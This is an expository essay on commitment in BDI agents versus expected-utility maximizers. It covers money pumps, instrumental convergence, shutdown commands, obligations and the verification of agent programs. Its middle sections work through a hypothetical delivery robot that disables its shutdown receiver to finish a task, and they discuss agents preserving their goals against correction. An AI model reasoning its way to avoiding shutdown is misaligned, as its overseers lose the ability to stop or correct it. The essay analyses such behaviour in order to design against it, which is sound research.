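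One objection is that the rule makes her choice depend on something she can no longer have. Under the rule, a second woman who started the evening with a theater ticket and $100 may buy the concert ticket for $5, while the first may not, although they now have the same possessions and prospects. A maximizer considers only what can still happen. But when the woman's preferences permit either choice, it isn't clear why letting her history decide between them should count against the rule.

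The rule works less well when circumstances change unexpectedly. Suppose the theater cancels the play and gives no refunds. Paying $5 for the concert ticket is now clearly sensible, but it would leave the woman with the concert and $95. She earlier turned down the concert with $100, so a strict reading of the rule forbids the purchase. The rule also forbids keeping $100 and a worthless ticket, since that too is worse than what she turned down. It needs an exception for changed circumstances, and a designer would have to decide which changes count, a problem the designers of filter overrides also faced.

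Critics also worry that the rule will gradually make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After the first trade, the woman refuses every offer of the concert plus less than $100, much as she would if she had ranked the play above those offers. Her choices narrow as she turns down more options. How much they narrow depends on which offers she gets, and she can still choose freely among options that are not worse than anything she has given up.

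The money pump therefore shows that an agent without a complete ranking needs some other protection against exploitation, such as a lasting plan or a memory of what it has given up, but not that an agent has to maximize expected utility.

### Would a self-improving system become a maximizer?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to become expected-utility maximizers. The argument starts from the idea that such a system looks for changes to its own program that would help it get what it wants. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, as when someone with circular preferences pays for the same three tickets again and again, and other agents can exploit them. The system therefore has a reason to remove the inconsistencies. According to the standard theorems, an agent whose preferences meet all the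 requirements of consistency acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. (Omohundro also argued that such systems would share certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.)

Those theorems require completeness, but the woman with the tickets can avoid exploitation without it. If she could rewrite her own preferences, the threat of a money pump would give her a reason to adopt Thornley's rule or a habit of keeping plans, but not to invent a ranking of concerts and plays.

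There is a better argument for Omohundro's conclusion, which concerns missed gains instead of losses. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, made a case of this kind in 2023. Suppose an assistant program serves two business partners and makes a change only if it is no worse for either of them. On half of all days, it could make a change that gives the first partner 10 and costs the second 1. On the other days, it could make one that gives the second 10 and costs the first 1. The assistant rejects both changes, and nobody gains anything. If it accepted both, each partner could expect

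$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4.5$$

per day. The assistant's own standard therefore favors a policy of accepting. If it could modify itself, it would have reason to adopt this policy, and it would then behave as if it were adding up the partners' gains and maximizing the total.

The argument gives the assistant a reason to settle only those comparisons where both partners can expect to benefit. If all the opportunities favored the first partner, the second would have nothing to gain from the bargain. This route to maximization also depends on commitment, because the assistant has to keep to the policy after it learns what kind of day it is, when one partner is certain to lose.

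Limited computing power gives a self-improving system another reason to keep its commitments. A 20-by-20 Tileworld has about $10^{123}$ states, and no improvement to a program would let it examine them all. A self-improving system built to maximize its score might well give itself plans, a filter and a rule for reconsidering, as Bratman's designer would. Omohundro could then be right about the standard the system uses to evaluate its own design, even if its everyday reasoning resembled a BDI agent's.

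Knowing that an agent is a "maximizer" also helps us predict little about what it will do. For any sequence of actions, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other, so even a delivery robot that never reconsiders its plan maximizes some utility function. The claim is informative only if it specifies what the utility depends on. A robot whose utility depends only on where the parcel ends up will drop its plan when it finds a better one, but it may not if its utility also depends on keeping its promises.

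Omohundro's argument applies directly only to systems that can change their own programs. The delivery robot can't write new plans for itself or change its interpreter. But its owners can, and if the robot regularly lost money in trades or passed up easy gains, they would have a reason to reprogram or replace it. This could move the design toward maximization even if the robot had no desire to maximize. The strength of the owners' incentive depends on how large the losses are compared with the cost of the computing, testing and redesign needed to prevent them.

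## Whether committed agents are easier to stop and correct

Owners who want to reprogram or replace a robot usually have to stop it first. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable expected-utility maximizer with almost any goal would try to prevent this. A BDI agent's plans narrow what it considers, which might make it easier to stop, but its designers also built it to resist dropping those plans.

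### Why a maximizer might disable its switch

Suppose the caretaker can stop the delivery robot by radio, and the robot could disable its receiver before setting off. The numbers are illustrative. Delivering the parcel is worth 10 to the robot, and being stopped on the way is worth 0. The robot estimates a 0.3 chance that the caretaker will stop it, and disabling the receiver lowers its utility by 1.

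$$EU(\text{leave the receiver on}) = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

$$EU(\text{disable it}) = 10 - 1 = 9$$

A maximizer disables the receiver. It doesn't have to value its own existence to do this, because being stopped matters to it only if the parcel then goes undelivered. If delivery is worth $V$, the chance of being stopped is $p$ and disabling the receiver lowers utility by $c$, it disables the receiver whenever $pV > c$. Here it would leave the receiver on if the chance of a stop were below 0.1, or if disabling the receiver lowered utility by more than 3.

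The same reasoning seems to work for goals that have nothing to do with parcels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that some means are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's examples: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. A spare battery, for instance, would help with nearly any errand. Bostrom also held that an intelligent system could have any final goal, so we can't rely on its intelligence to make it share ours. From these two claims he tentatively concluded that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe.

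Even a modest goal can lead a machine to take extreme actions. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, retell Bostrom's story of a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine makes them but can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

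### How many goals the argument covers

Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, since doing so would delay the milk.

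Gallow then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires. In his model, a function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how well it satisfies the agent. We draw each number at random and independently of the others, favoring no outcome. "Parcel delivered with the receiver on" and "parcel delivered with the receiver disabled" count as different outcomes, because an agent might care how the parcel gets delivered. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. A robot with random desires would therefore be as likely to leave the receiver on as to disable it, if those were its only options.

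With three or more options, some acts become likelier than others. If the numbers come from a single bell curve, the agent tends to favor acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of outcome $W$ if the agent does $A$. Disabling the receiver leads to one outcome for certain and scores 1. Leaving it on scores $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.76. If the robot had a third option that also scored 0.76, it would disable the receiver with a probability of about 36%, against 32% for each of the others. The bias points toward avoiding shutdown in this example, but it is small.

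Gallow finds two further biases in agents with random desires. They tend to make choices that leave them more choices later, and in many simple cases they tend to keep their present desires. The first bias applies to committed agents too. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking any prize ends the game. A resolute agent, which picks a whole plan and sticks to it, will probably wait, because only one of the plans takes the first prize. An agent that decides afresh each day will probably wait as well, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

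However, keeping options open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because more plans begin with playing.

The bias toward keeping one's desires is the most relevant to correction. Gallow grants that it might make an agent unwilling to be shut down by people who want to change its desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because giving up a goal isn't in itself a failure to pursue it by the right means. A robot that did protect its goals could still be rational on their account, since they argue only that rationality doesn't require it to.

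Other philosophers question different steps of the argument. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

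Gallow's results count against the claim that rationality alone makes shutdown avoidance likely. They do much less to weaken the comparison of 7 with 9, because they assume randomly drawn desires, whereas the delivery robot's owners gave it a task. In the example, its utility depends only on that task and the penalty for disabling the receiver. Gallow mentions that training an agent for a task might well give it a desire to perform that task, but he sets this possibility aside. Such a desire would make the agent's goal more predictable but would also give it a reason to finish the task. "No more likely than not" is also not very reassuring. On his assumptions, an agent with four options takes each of them with a probability of at least 12.5%, which is a lot if one of them is disabling the receiver.

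### The same choice for a BDI robot

The robot from the AgentSpeak program has five plans, and none of them disables anything. It therefore never compares 7 with 9, and it leaves the receiver on. This protection doesn't depend on the robot having intentions, because an expected-utility maximizer whose list of acts contained only the robot's routes would leave the receiver on too.

A short plan library doesn't guarantee that the caretaker can stop the robot, either. Suppose one route to the lab goes through a basement that the radio signal doesn't reach. The robot may take this route because the other doors are blocked. While it is there, it is as hard to stop as if it had disabled the receiver, although no plan in its library mentions the receiver.

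Suppose the designer adds a planner that can build new plans from the robot's basic actions, as some researchers have done for BDI languages. The robot intends to deliver the parcel, so its means-end reasoner searches for ways to make the delivery succeed, and disabling the receiver is one of them. The compatibility filter doesn't reject this option, because it doesn't conflict with any plan the robot has adopted. If deliberation uses expected utility, the robot disables the receiver, just as the maximizer did.

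Whether the robot tries to avoid being stopped also depends on how well its planner handles uncertainty. A planner that assumes every action will have its most likely result would ignore a 0.3 chance of being stopped, but would start looking for a way to prevent it if the chance rose above one half. If the robot were built like the 1988 architecture, its opportunity analyzer, which proposes ways to avoid threats, could also suggest doing so when the robot saw the caretaker reach for the transmitter.

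The designer could also give the robot a standing intention to remain stoppable. Disabling the receiver conflicts with this intention, so the filter rejects that option before the robot calculates anything. This protection does come from the role of intentions in the architecture, but it has three weak points.

The first is the filter override. If it lets through any option that looks better than the current plan by more than 1, the robot will consider disabling the receiver, because 9 − 7 = 2. It will then choose to disable the receiver unless staying stoppable has a value of its own. The designer has to exempt the intention to stay stoppable from the override or give it enough weight in deliberation.

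The second weak point is a filter that checks only for overlaps in time and place. Such a filter would allow the agent to disable a receiver, because doing so takes a moment and needn't overlap with anything. To reject the basement route as well, the filter would have to work out where the signal reaches. The test is supposed to take little computation, but it requires more reasoning as the number of ways to become unstoppable grows.

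A standing intention doesn't end when the robot achieves something, so it resembles what de Silva and colleagues call a maintenance goal. Their example is a goal to keep a battery charged, which can trigger a plan when the charge falls below 20%. A program with such a goal typically acts when the condition fails or is about to fail. If the robot reacts only once its receiver is off, it switches the receiver back on after a period in which nobody could have stopped it. To prevent this, the filter has to apply the intention before the receiver is off.

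### What happens when someone just says "stop"

Leaving the receiver on doesn't determine how the robot will respond to a message. Suppose the caretaker sends the word "stop" without giving a reason while the robot is in the corridor with parcel 7. The robot believes that he sent it.

A blindly committed robot keeps its intention because the parcel isn't in the lab yet. A single-minded robot keeps it too, because a message from the caretaker doesn't make delivery impossible. To stop this robot, the caretaker would have to take the parcel away or lock the lab, and if he locked the lab, a capable robot might first look for another way in.

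An open-minded robot stops only if the message removes delivery from its goals, and Rao and Georgeff's logic doesn't supply rules for that. The designer could add a rule that delivery is a goal only while the caretaker wants it. This would work if the caretaker no longer wanted the parcel delivered. But if he still wanted it delivered and only needed the robot to stand still while someone carried a ladder past, the message would leave the goal in place and the robot would drive on.

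Cohen and Levesque's goals that depend on a reason have a similar gap. If the reason is that the caretaker wants the parcel delivered, learning that he doesn't allows the robot to drop its goal but doesn't require it to. These theories mostly describe when an agent may give something up, but the caretaker needs a rule for when it must. Even an agent that drops the right intention may keep moving because it has another delivery to make.

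### Building in commands to abort and suspend

Programmers can make a stop command change the agent's goals directly instead of giving the agent new evidence to consider. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes aborting a task from failing at it. When a plan fails, the agent still needs to do the task and may reasonably try again, whereas an abort removes that need.

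The distinction between aborting a plan and aborting a goal matters because BDI programs are good at recovering from failure. If the caretaker stops only the robot's plan for leaving by the main door, the robot may treat this as a failed attempt and leave by the side door. Thangarajah and colleagues noted that an agent whose plan has been aborted can choose another plan for the same goal. To end the delivery, the caretaker has to abort the goal.

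*Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) extended this work and defined four operations. *Dropping* a goal ends work on it, while *aborting* lets the agent clean up first. *Suspending* halts the work so that the agent can continue later, and *resuming* restarts it after any necessary preparation.

Their example involves CALO, a research assistant program that Apple's Siri developed from. Alice has asked CALO to help her submit a conference paper. CALO has obtained an internal number for the paper and asked her manager for clearance, and it is tracking her writing while it waits for an answer. Alice then finds she can't attend and tells CALO to abort.

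1. CALO works down from the main goal to the plans that are currently running, which are those for obtaining clearance and tracking the writing.
2. It aborts these plans and runs their clean-up procedures. For the clearance plan, this means telling the manager that Alice no longer needs an answer.
3. It drops the two subgoals, and doesn't look for other ways to achieve them.
4. It runs the clean-up procedure for the plan above them, which cancels the paper's number.
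5. It drops the main goal.

To suspend a goal, CALO works in the other direction. It first marks the main goal inactive so that nothing new starts, then suspends what is below it. If Alice later returns to the paper, CALO has to send the clearance request again.

Most importantly for safety, these operations come before the normal steps of the agent's cycle. CALO doesn't deliberate about whether to abort, and its commitment to the paper doesn't affect the result. This is much closer to what the caretaker needs than any of the three commitment strategies.

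Existing languages offered only parts of this. Harland and colleagues found that Jason and Jadex could suspend and resume goals, but aborting a goal in either language dropped it without cleaning up. GOAL could drop goals but not suspend them. A programmer could still write the clean-up by hand.

The method doesn't cover when or why an agent should abort, so someone has to connect the caretaker's message to the command. The agent also finishes any basic action it has already started. If `drive_to(lab)` is one basic action, the robot drives all the way to the lab before it stops. The designer can divide the drive into shorter actions or install a separate emergency brake.

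A robot told to stop while carrying a dangerous chemical shouldn't just put it down in the corridor, so it should clean up first. Harland and colleagues assume that the clean-up procedure always finishes without failing or being aborted, even though it can be any program, including one with its own goals and plans. Their theory therefore doesn't cover a second stop command, which the caretaker might give on seeing the robot take the chemical to the wrong cupboard. They accept that simply dropping a goal may be appropriate in an emergency.

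Suspension also leaves the agent some discretion. Its designer can attach a condition for resuming, and when that condition is met, the agent deliberates about whether the task is still worth doing. This is sensible for Alice's paper, but if the caretaker suspended the robot because he distrusted its judgment, the robot shouldn't decide whether to resume.

Harland and colleagues tested their design in a prototype and left proofs of its properties to future work. They also restricted it to goals that end once the agent achieves them. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues considered maintenance goals too, such as a robot's goal of keeping a room warm or a battery charged.

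An abort command doesn't change the comparison between 7 and 9. The robot can't deliberate about the command once it arrives, but a robot with a free planner could still disable the receiver beforehand. An abort command therefore works best alongside something that keeps the robot from interfering with it, such as a standing intention or a receiver the robot can't reach.

### Giving the agent an obligation to stop

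*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, extends the belief-desire-intention model with obligations and social norms that are represented separately from the agent's goals. A request to stop could then count as an obligation even if it didn't change what the agent wanted.

The agent still needs a way to settle conflicts. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) gave it separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and ranked them so that each component overrules those below it. They considered the six rankings that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires overruled its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking.

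Suppose the robot is obliged to stop but both intends and desires to deliver the parcel. It is certain to stop only under the two rankings that put obligations immediately after beliefs. In the agents that Broersen and colleagues call "simple-minded" or "stable", earlier intentions overrule obligations, so the robot keeps going. This can happen even in a "social" agent, which ranks obligations above desires. In their example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. The stability that makes intentions useful for planning can therefore make the robot harder for the caretaker to stop.

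Ranking obligations above intentions solves this conflict but leaves others. Beliefs still come first, so a robot that wrongly believes it can't stop can disregard an order to stop. Broersen and colleagues give the example of someone who ought to visit his mother-in-law but thinks he has no time. Obligations can also conflict with each other. If the caretaker orders the robot to stop and the head of the lab orders it to hurry, the robot needs a ranking of people as well as components, which the designer has to supply.

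The wording of an obligation also matters. A robot that must stop *if asked* can disable its receiver without violating that obligation, because nobody can then ask it to stop. It needs a further obligation to remain reachable. The architecture could take this further obligation into account early, because it works out the effects of a possible decision before the agent commits to it. Broersen and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with Al, who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris and must tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. This duty arises only if Al chooses Chris's task, but he should consider it before choosing. Likewise, before adopting a plan to disable its receiver, the robot could discover that the plan would break a rule.

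This depends on how far the robot gets in working out the effects. An agent computes only as much as its resources allow, and if it considers obligations late, it may run out of time before reaching them. The design also has a separate planning component that schedules actions to carry out the chosen intentions. If the agent doesn't check those actions against its obligations again, an intention to deliver the parcel could pass every test, and the planner could then choose to disable the receiver as a way of delivering it.

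### Separating commitment from small libraries and weak search

BDI agents are easier to predict and control in some respects, but intentions aren't always the reason. One way to test whether they are is to imagine an expected-utility maximizer with the same restrictions.

| What the BDI robot does | Where this comes from | Would a maximizer do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Never considers disabling its receiver | Small plan library | Yes, if its list of acts were equally short |
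| Fails to find a complicated way to avoid being stopped | Weak search | Yes, if it searched as little |
| Rejects disabling because it intends to stay stoppable | Intention and filter | Only if its utility function favored staying stoppable |
| Keeps a plan after a better one appears | Intention | Only if reconsidering cost too much or its utility favored keeping the plan |
| Overlooks a hazard that takes several inferences to find | Filter and weak search | Yes, if it also failed to make the inferences |
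| Ignores side effects that nobody wrote into its design | Incomplete specification | Yes |

The first two restrictions are useful, but they also limit what the robot can do for its owners, who will be tempted to loosen them by giving it more plans or a better planner. After the upgrade, the robot will still have its intentions, but they will keep it from considering a dangerous means only if one of them conflicts with that means.

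Commitment makes some behavior easier to predict. A person who knows that the robot has decided on the side door knows where it will be in a minute, even if the traffic in the corridor changes, whereas a maximizer that constantly recalculates might turn around. This advantage doesn't require a small plan library, though it shrinks as the override becomes more sensitive. It helps the caretaker find the robot more than it helps him stop it.

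BDI agents are also less likely to behave like the machine that kept counting paperclips. An ordinary BDI program either believes something or doesn't. Once it believes it has made a million paperclips, it can drop the goal, and the remaining chance of a mistake gives it no reason to continue. This advantage depends on both all-or-nothing beliefs and a rule for ending goals. De Silva and colleagues note that agents with uncertain beliefs will need a new way to define when a goal has been achieved. A threshold such as 99% confidence would let the agent finish, whereas a maximizer would keep counting as long as the extra certainty was worth the resources it used.

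A committed agent can persist with the wrong goal. A single-minded robot keeps delivering a parcel even after it has stopped wanting to. A maximizer wouldn't, but one with the wrong utility function has a worse problem, because it may resist correction of that function. Owners of a BDI agent at least have a separate goal they can find and remove, unless the agent has prevented them from reaching it.

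A robot that seldom reconsiders has fewer chances to notice that it could disable its receiver, but also fewer chances to notice that it is about to drive a chemical under the sprinklers. Adjusting the filter's sensitivity reduces one danger only by increasing the other. To avoid this trade-off, the designer has to sort options by content, which she can do only for cases she has thought of. The filter must always let through warnings and stop requests, and never let through an attempt to block them.

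Having intentions also doesn't make an agent careful about side effects. Ann expects her filling to hurt but doesn't intend the pain, so she is free to avoid it but not obliged to. The robot that goes through the basement doesn't intend to be out of reach, but it has no reason to choose another route unless it has a plan or an obligation to remain reachable. A maximizer takes side effects into account if its utility function covers them, so with both kinds of agent somebody has to specify what matters.

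Intentions resist reconsideration, which helps the owner when the robot intends to remain stoppable but hinders her when it intends to deliver a parcel. The order in which the robot adopts these intentions also matters. If it has already planned a route through the basement, a later request to stay within reach conflicts with that plan, and the filter may reject the request. A designer who relies on a standing intention to remain stoppable should therefore install it before the robot accepts its first delivery.

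## What can be proved or tested about a BDI program

A designer who gives the delivery robot a standing intention to remain stoppable will want evidence that the robot keeps to it, including in situations she hasn't thought of. She can run the program many times and watch what it does, or she can try to prove properties of all its possible runs.

### Searching every state of a program

Model checking is an automated way to prove that a program has a certain property. The model checker starts from the program's initial state, follows every possible choice and input, and looks for a violation of the property. If it visits every reachable state without finding one, the property holds for all runs. If it finds one, it can report the steps that led there. The search can finish only if the program has a finite number of states.

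Suppose the designer wants to prove that whenever the delivery robot intends to reach the lab, it will eventually believe that it is there. Her five-plan program fails this check because trolleys can block both doors, and then no plan applies. The checker would find such a run even if she hadn't thought of a second trolley, as long as the inputs she gave it allow for one.

This property mentions an intention and a belief, and a BDI program stores both where a checker can read them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used a checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's actual code instead of a simplified model of it. Its properties combine "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) with statements about an agent $x$:

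- $\mathbf{B}_x f$: the agent believes $f$.
- $\mathbf{G}_x f$: the agent has the goal $f$.
- $\mathbf{I}_x f$: the agent has the goal $f$ and has selected a plan that can achieve it.
- $\mathbf{A}_x f$: the last action that changed the environment was $f$, and the agent took it.

In one of their examples, a robot $l$ lifts rubble off earthquake victims until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that it will free the person, because that report may never come. But the checker could prove

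$$\mathbf{B}_l\,\mathrm{human}(X,Y) \Rightarrow \Diamond\big(\mathbf{I}_l\,\mathrm{free(human)} \lor \mathbf{B}_l\,\mathrm{free(human)}\big)$$

If the robot believes that there is a person at position $(X,Y)$, it will eventually intend to free the person or believe that the person is free.

Here, a goal with a selected plan counts as an intention even if it never stops the agent from considering anything else, so a proof of this kind doesn't show that the agent has the commitment Bratman described.

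### A car that accelerates only when it believes it is safe

Dennis and colleagues also checked an agent for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car near the speed limit and at a safe distance from the car in front. They wrote it in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language whose plans look much like AgentSpeak's. These are the main parts of the single-lane version, in simplified notation:

```
can_accelerate :- safe & not driver_accelerates
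                       & not driver_brakes

+!at_speed_limit : can_accelerate
    <- accelerate; wait.

+!at_speed_limit : not can_accelerate
    <- wait until can_accelerate.

-safe : not driver_brakes
    <- brake.

+driver_accelerates : safe & not driver_brakes
    <- accelerate.

+driver_brakes
    <- brake.
```

The first rule defines when the agent believes that it can accelerate. The agent uses the next two plans to pursue its goal of driving at the speed limit. The trigger `-safe` means that the agent has stopped believing that the distance is safe. The last two plans respond to the driver's pedals.

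The property to check was

$$\Box\big(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\mathrm{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{car}\,\mathrm{safe}\big)$$

which means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The checker also needed a substitute for input from the road. A separate component turns the car's continuous measurements into simple beliefs for the agent. Dennis and colleagues read that component's code and found that it could send only four beliefs: `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. They supplied these at random, and the checker followed every possibility. It therefore covered cases that a traffic simulation might never produce, such as a failed sensor making the driver seem to brake and accelerate at once.

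The property held because both plans that accelerate require `safe`. With so few plans, a reader can see this without the checker. If the programmer had left `safe` out of the plan for the accelerator pedal, the checker would have found a run in which the driver pressed the pedal when the car was too close to the one ahead, and the agent accelerated.

A second version, which can change lanes, is harder to check by eye. This agent follows the British rule of keeping left except to overtake. It switches between two modes, drops goals when the traffic changes, and receives seven beliefs from outside, which makes 128 combinations. The checker proved that the agent moves left or right only if it believes that moving in that direction is safe.

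### What the proof leaves out

Dennis and colleagues aimed to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They describe their guarantees as concerning the system's decisions and not its external effects, so they did not try to prove that nothing bad ever happens, which is the aim of a conventional safety proof.

The belief `safe`, which the car computes from positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time, could be false. Suppose a programmer left out the distance the car covers at its present speed before it reacts. At 30 meters per second, with a reaction time of half a second, the car would believe itself safe when it was at least 15 meters too close. The model checker would still report that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe.

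To say something about the road, one has to add a premise about the sensors and the calculation:

$$\Box(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\mathrm{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}_{car}\,\mathrm{safe}) \;\land\; \Box(\mathbf{B}_{car}\,\mathrm{safe} \rightarrow \mathrm{safe}) \;\Rightarrow\; \Box(\mathbf{A}_{car}\,\mathrm{accelerate} \rightarrow \mathrm{safe})$$

Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars obeying this distance rule don't collide, given certain limits on braking and reaction time. The proof about the agent can be combined with theirs, but the second premise still needs evidence from engineers who test sensors.

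Dennis and colleagues regard this division as an advantage because it makes the assumptions explicit. In their rescue example, a robot searches a 3-by-3 grid for a person. The checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the two may never be in the same square at the same time. A detailed simulation of the disaster could have contained the same assumption in its code, where a buyer of the robot would probably never see it.

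With this method, the designer could prove that the delivery robot never starts a new drive while it believes that the caretaker has told it to stop. She couldn't use it to prove that the caretaker's message will reach the robot in the basement, unless she gave the robot beliefs about radio coverage and someone established that they were accurate. The proof also covers only the plans she checked, so if she later adds a planner that constructs new ones, she has to start the proof again.

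### What an exhaustive search costs

Dennis and colleagues published running times for checks on another agent, which controls a satellite flying in formation. The satellite has three thrusters, each with a spare fuel line that the agent can switch to after a leak. They ran the checks on a MacBook with 8 GB of memory. "States" here are combinations of a program state and a stage in checking the property.

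| What the checker proved | Thrusters that could fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, provided that switching fuel lines always repairs the thruster | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

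All three results assume that the agent gets a flight plan when it asks for one, and the first two also assume that following the plan takes it to the right place. The researchers wanted the second result for all three thrusters, but the extra conditions made the problem too large to set up in a reasonable time.

Even so, model checking found situations that the plans didn't cover, although the team had already tested the agent in simulation and on physical models in a laboratory. For instance, a report of a broken thruster could arrive after the satellite had abandoned its maneuver, or a repaired thruster could break again. The team added plans for these cases. This is some of the best evidence for the method, since it found mistakes in a program that wasn't originally written with verification in mind.

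The search was manageable partly because Dennis and colleagues assumed that the agent reasons instantaneously, so its incoming information changes only when it acts. Bratman and colleagues had designed their architecture for agents whose reasoning takes time while the world changes. The assumption may matter little for a satellite that deliberates for a tenth of a second, but the proof doesn't cover an agent whose information goes out of date while it is still deliberating.

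When they checked several satellites together, the researchers also assumed that each satellite would receive only the messages they had identified by reading the other satellites' programs. The results therefore don't cover corrupted messages or a hostile sender.

### How many behaviors a small program has

Testing takes less computation than an exhaustive search because it runs only some of the cases. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) works out how many cases there are by counting the different sequences of successful and failed actions that a program could produce while pursuing one goal.

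Their smallest main example has three levels of goals. Each goal has two plans. Each plan above the bottom level has two subgoals, with one action before the first, one between them and one after the second. Each bottom-level plan has a single action. The program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures uses only 13 of the actions.

Suppose first that the agent gives up as soon as anything fails. A goal at the bottom level has two plans, so it can succeed in two ways. A goal one level up also has two plans, each of which needs two bottom-level goals to succeed, so it can succeed in 2 × 2² = 8 ways. The top goal, one level higher, can succeed in 2 × 8² = 128 ways.

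But most BDI platforms try another plan when one fails. With plans *a* and *b* of one action each, a goal can succeed in four ways: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. The extra possibilities multiply at each level.

| Levels of goals | Successful behaviors if the agent gives up | Successful behaviors if it tries the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
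| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

There are also about 18 trillion ways to fail. An ordinary program of 62 statements without loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and most have far fewer.

Winikoff and Cranefield found the same effect in a real design, a workflow system with 57 goals at the carmaker Daimler. Even if every lowest-level plan has only one action, recovery from failure raises the number of successful behaviors from 294,912 to nearly a trillion.

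The same recovery mechanism makes the agents reliable. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of failing in a tree with three levels, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan. The top goal then fails 72% of the time without recovery and 0.8% of the time with it. This makes testing harder, because there are many different ways to fail and ordinary runs seldom reach them.

The counts exaggerate the difficulty for many programs because they assume that every plan for a goal is always suitable until the agent has tried it. The delivery robot, by contrast, has only one suitable way out of the mailroom once it knows that the main door is blocked. Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledged that their analysis was somewhat pessimistic. But they also assumed that the agent pursues its subgoals one at a time, and interleaving them would produce still more behaviors.

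The conclusion depends even more on what counts as enough testing. Winikoff and Cranefield used the "all paths" criterion, which requires a test for every possible sequence. Winikoff later turned to a weaker criterion, "all edges", which requires only that the tests cover each option at each choice point. In the 62-action program, each action can succeed or fail and the agent can select any of 42 plans. That makes 166 options, so 166 well-chosen tests are enough, and fewer will usually do because one run covers many options.

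A program can pass all of those tests and still contain a mistake that depends on its history. Suppose the main door is blocked in one test of the delivery robot, and nobody is in the lab to take the parcel in another. The robot may handle each failure correctly, but neither test would reveal that its battery runs out when both happen on the same trip. Winikoff and Cranefield had chosen the stricter criterion because what a plan does can depend on what earlier plans left behind. So 166 tests would be a reasonable minimum for the robot, but they wouldn't justify much confidence if it carried dangerous chemicals.

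Model checking can handle more behaviors than testing because different sequences often lead to the same state, and the checker needs to explore what follows that state only once. But the number of states also grows quickly, as it does in the satellite example. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checkers for agent programs could handle only quite small systems, and noted that an early checker for AgentSpeak left out failure handling, the feature that adds most of the behaviors.

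### Whether the methods have scaled

One response has been to verify different parts of a system with different tools. *Platooning*, in which automated vehicles follow each other closely in a convoy, needs correct decisions at the right time. AJPF can't check timing, so *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) used it only for the individual agent's decisions, and used a second tool, Uppaal, to check the timing of a simplified version of the agent. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added the space that each vehicle needs to the analysis. It showed that the agent follows the platoon's requirements and never intentionally chooses an unsafe option, but still described AJPF as resource-heavy.

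Dividing the work makes it practical to check larger systems, but someone has to make sure that the parts fit together. AJPF checks the code that will run in the vehicle, while Uppaal checks a simplified version of that code, and a mistake in the simplification could hide a fault.

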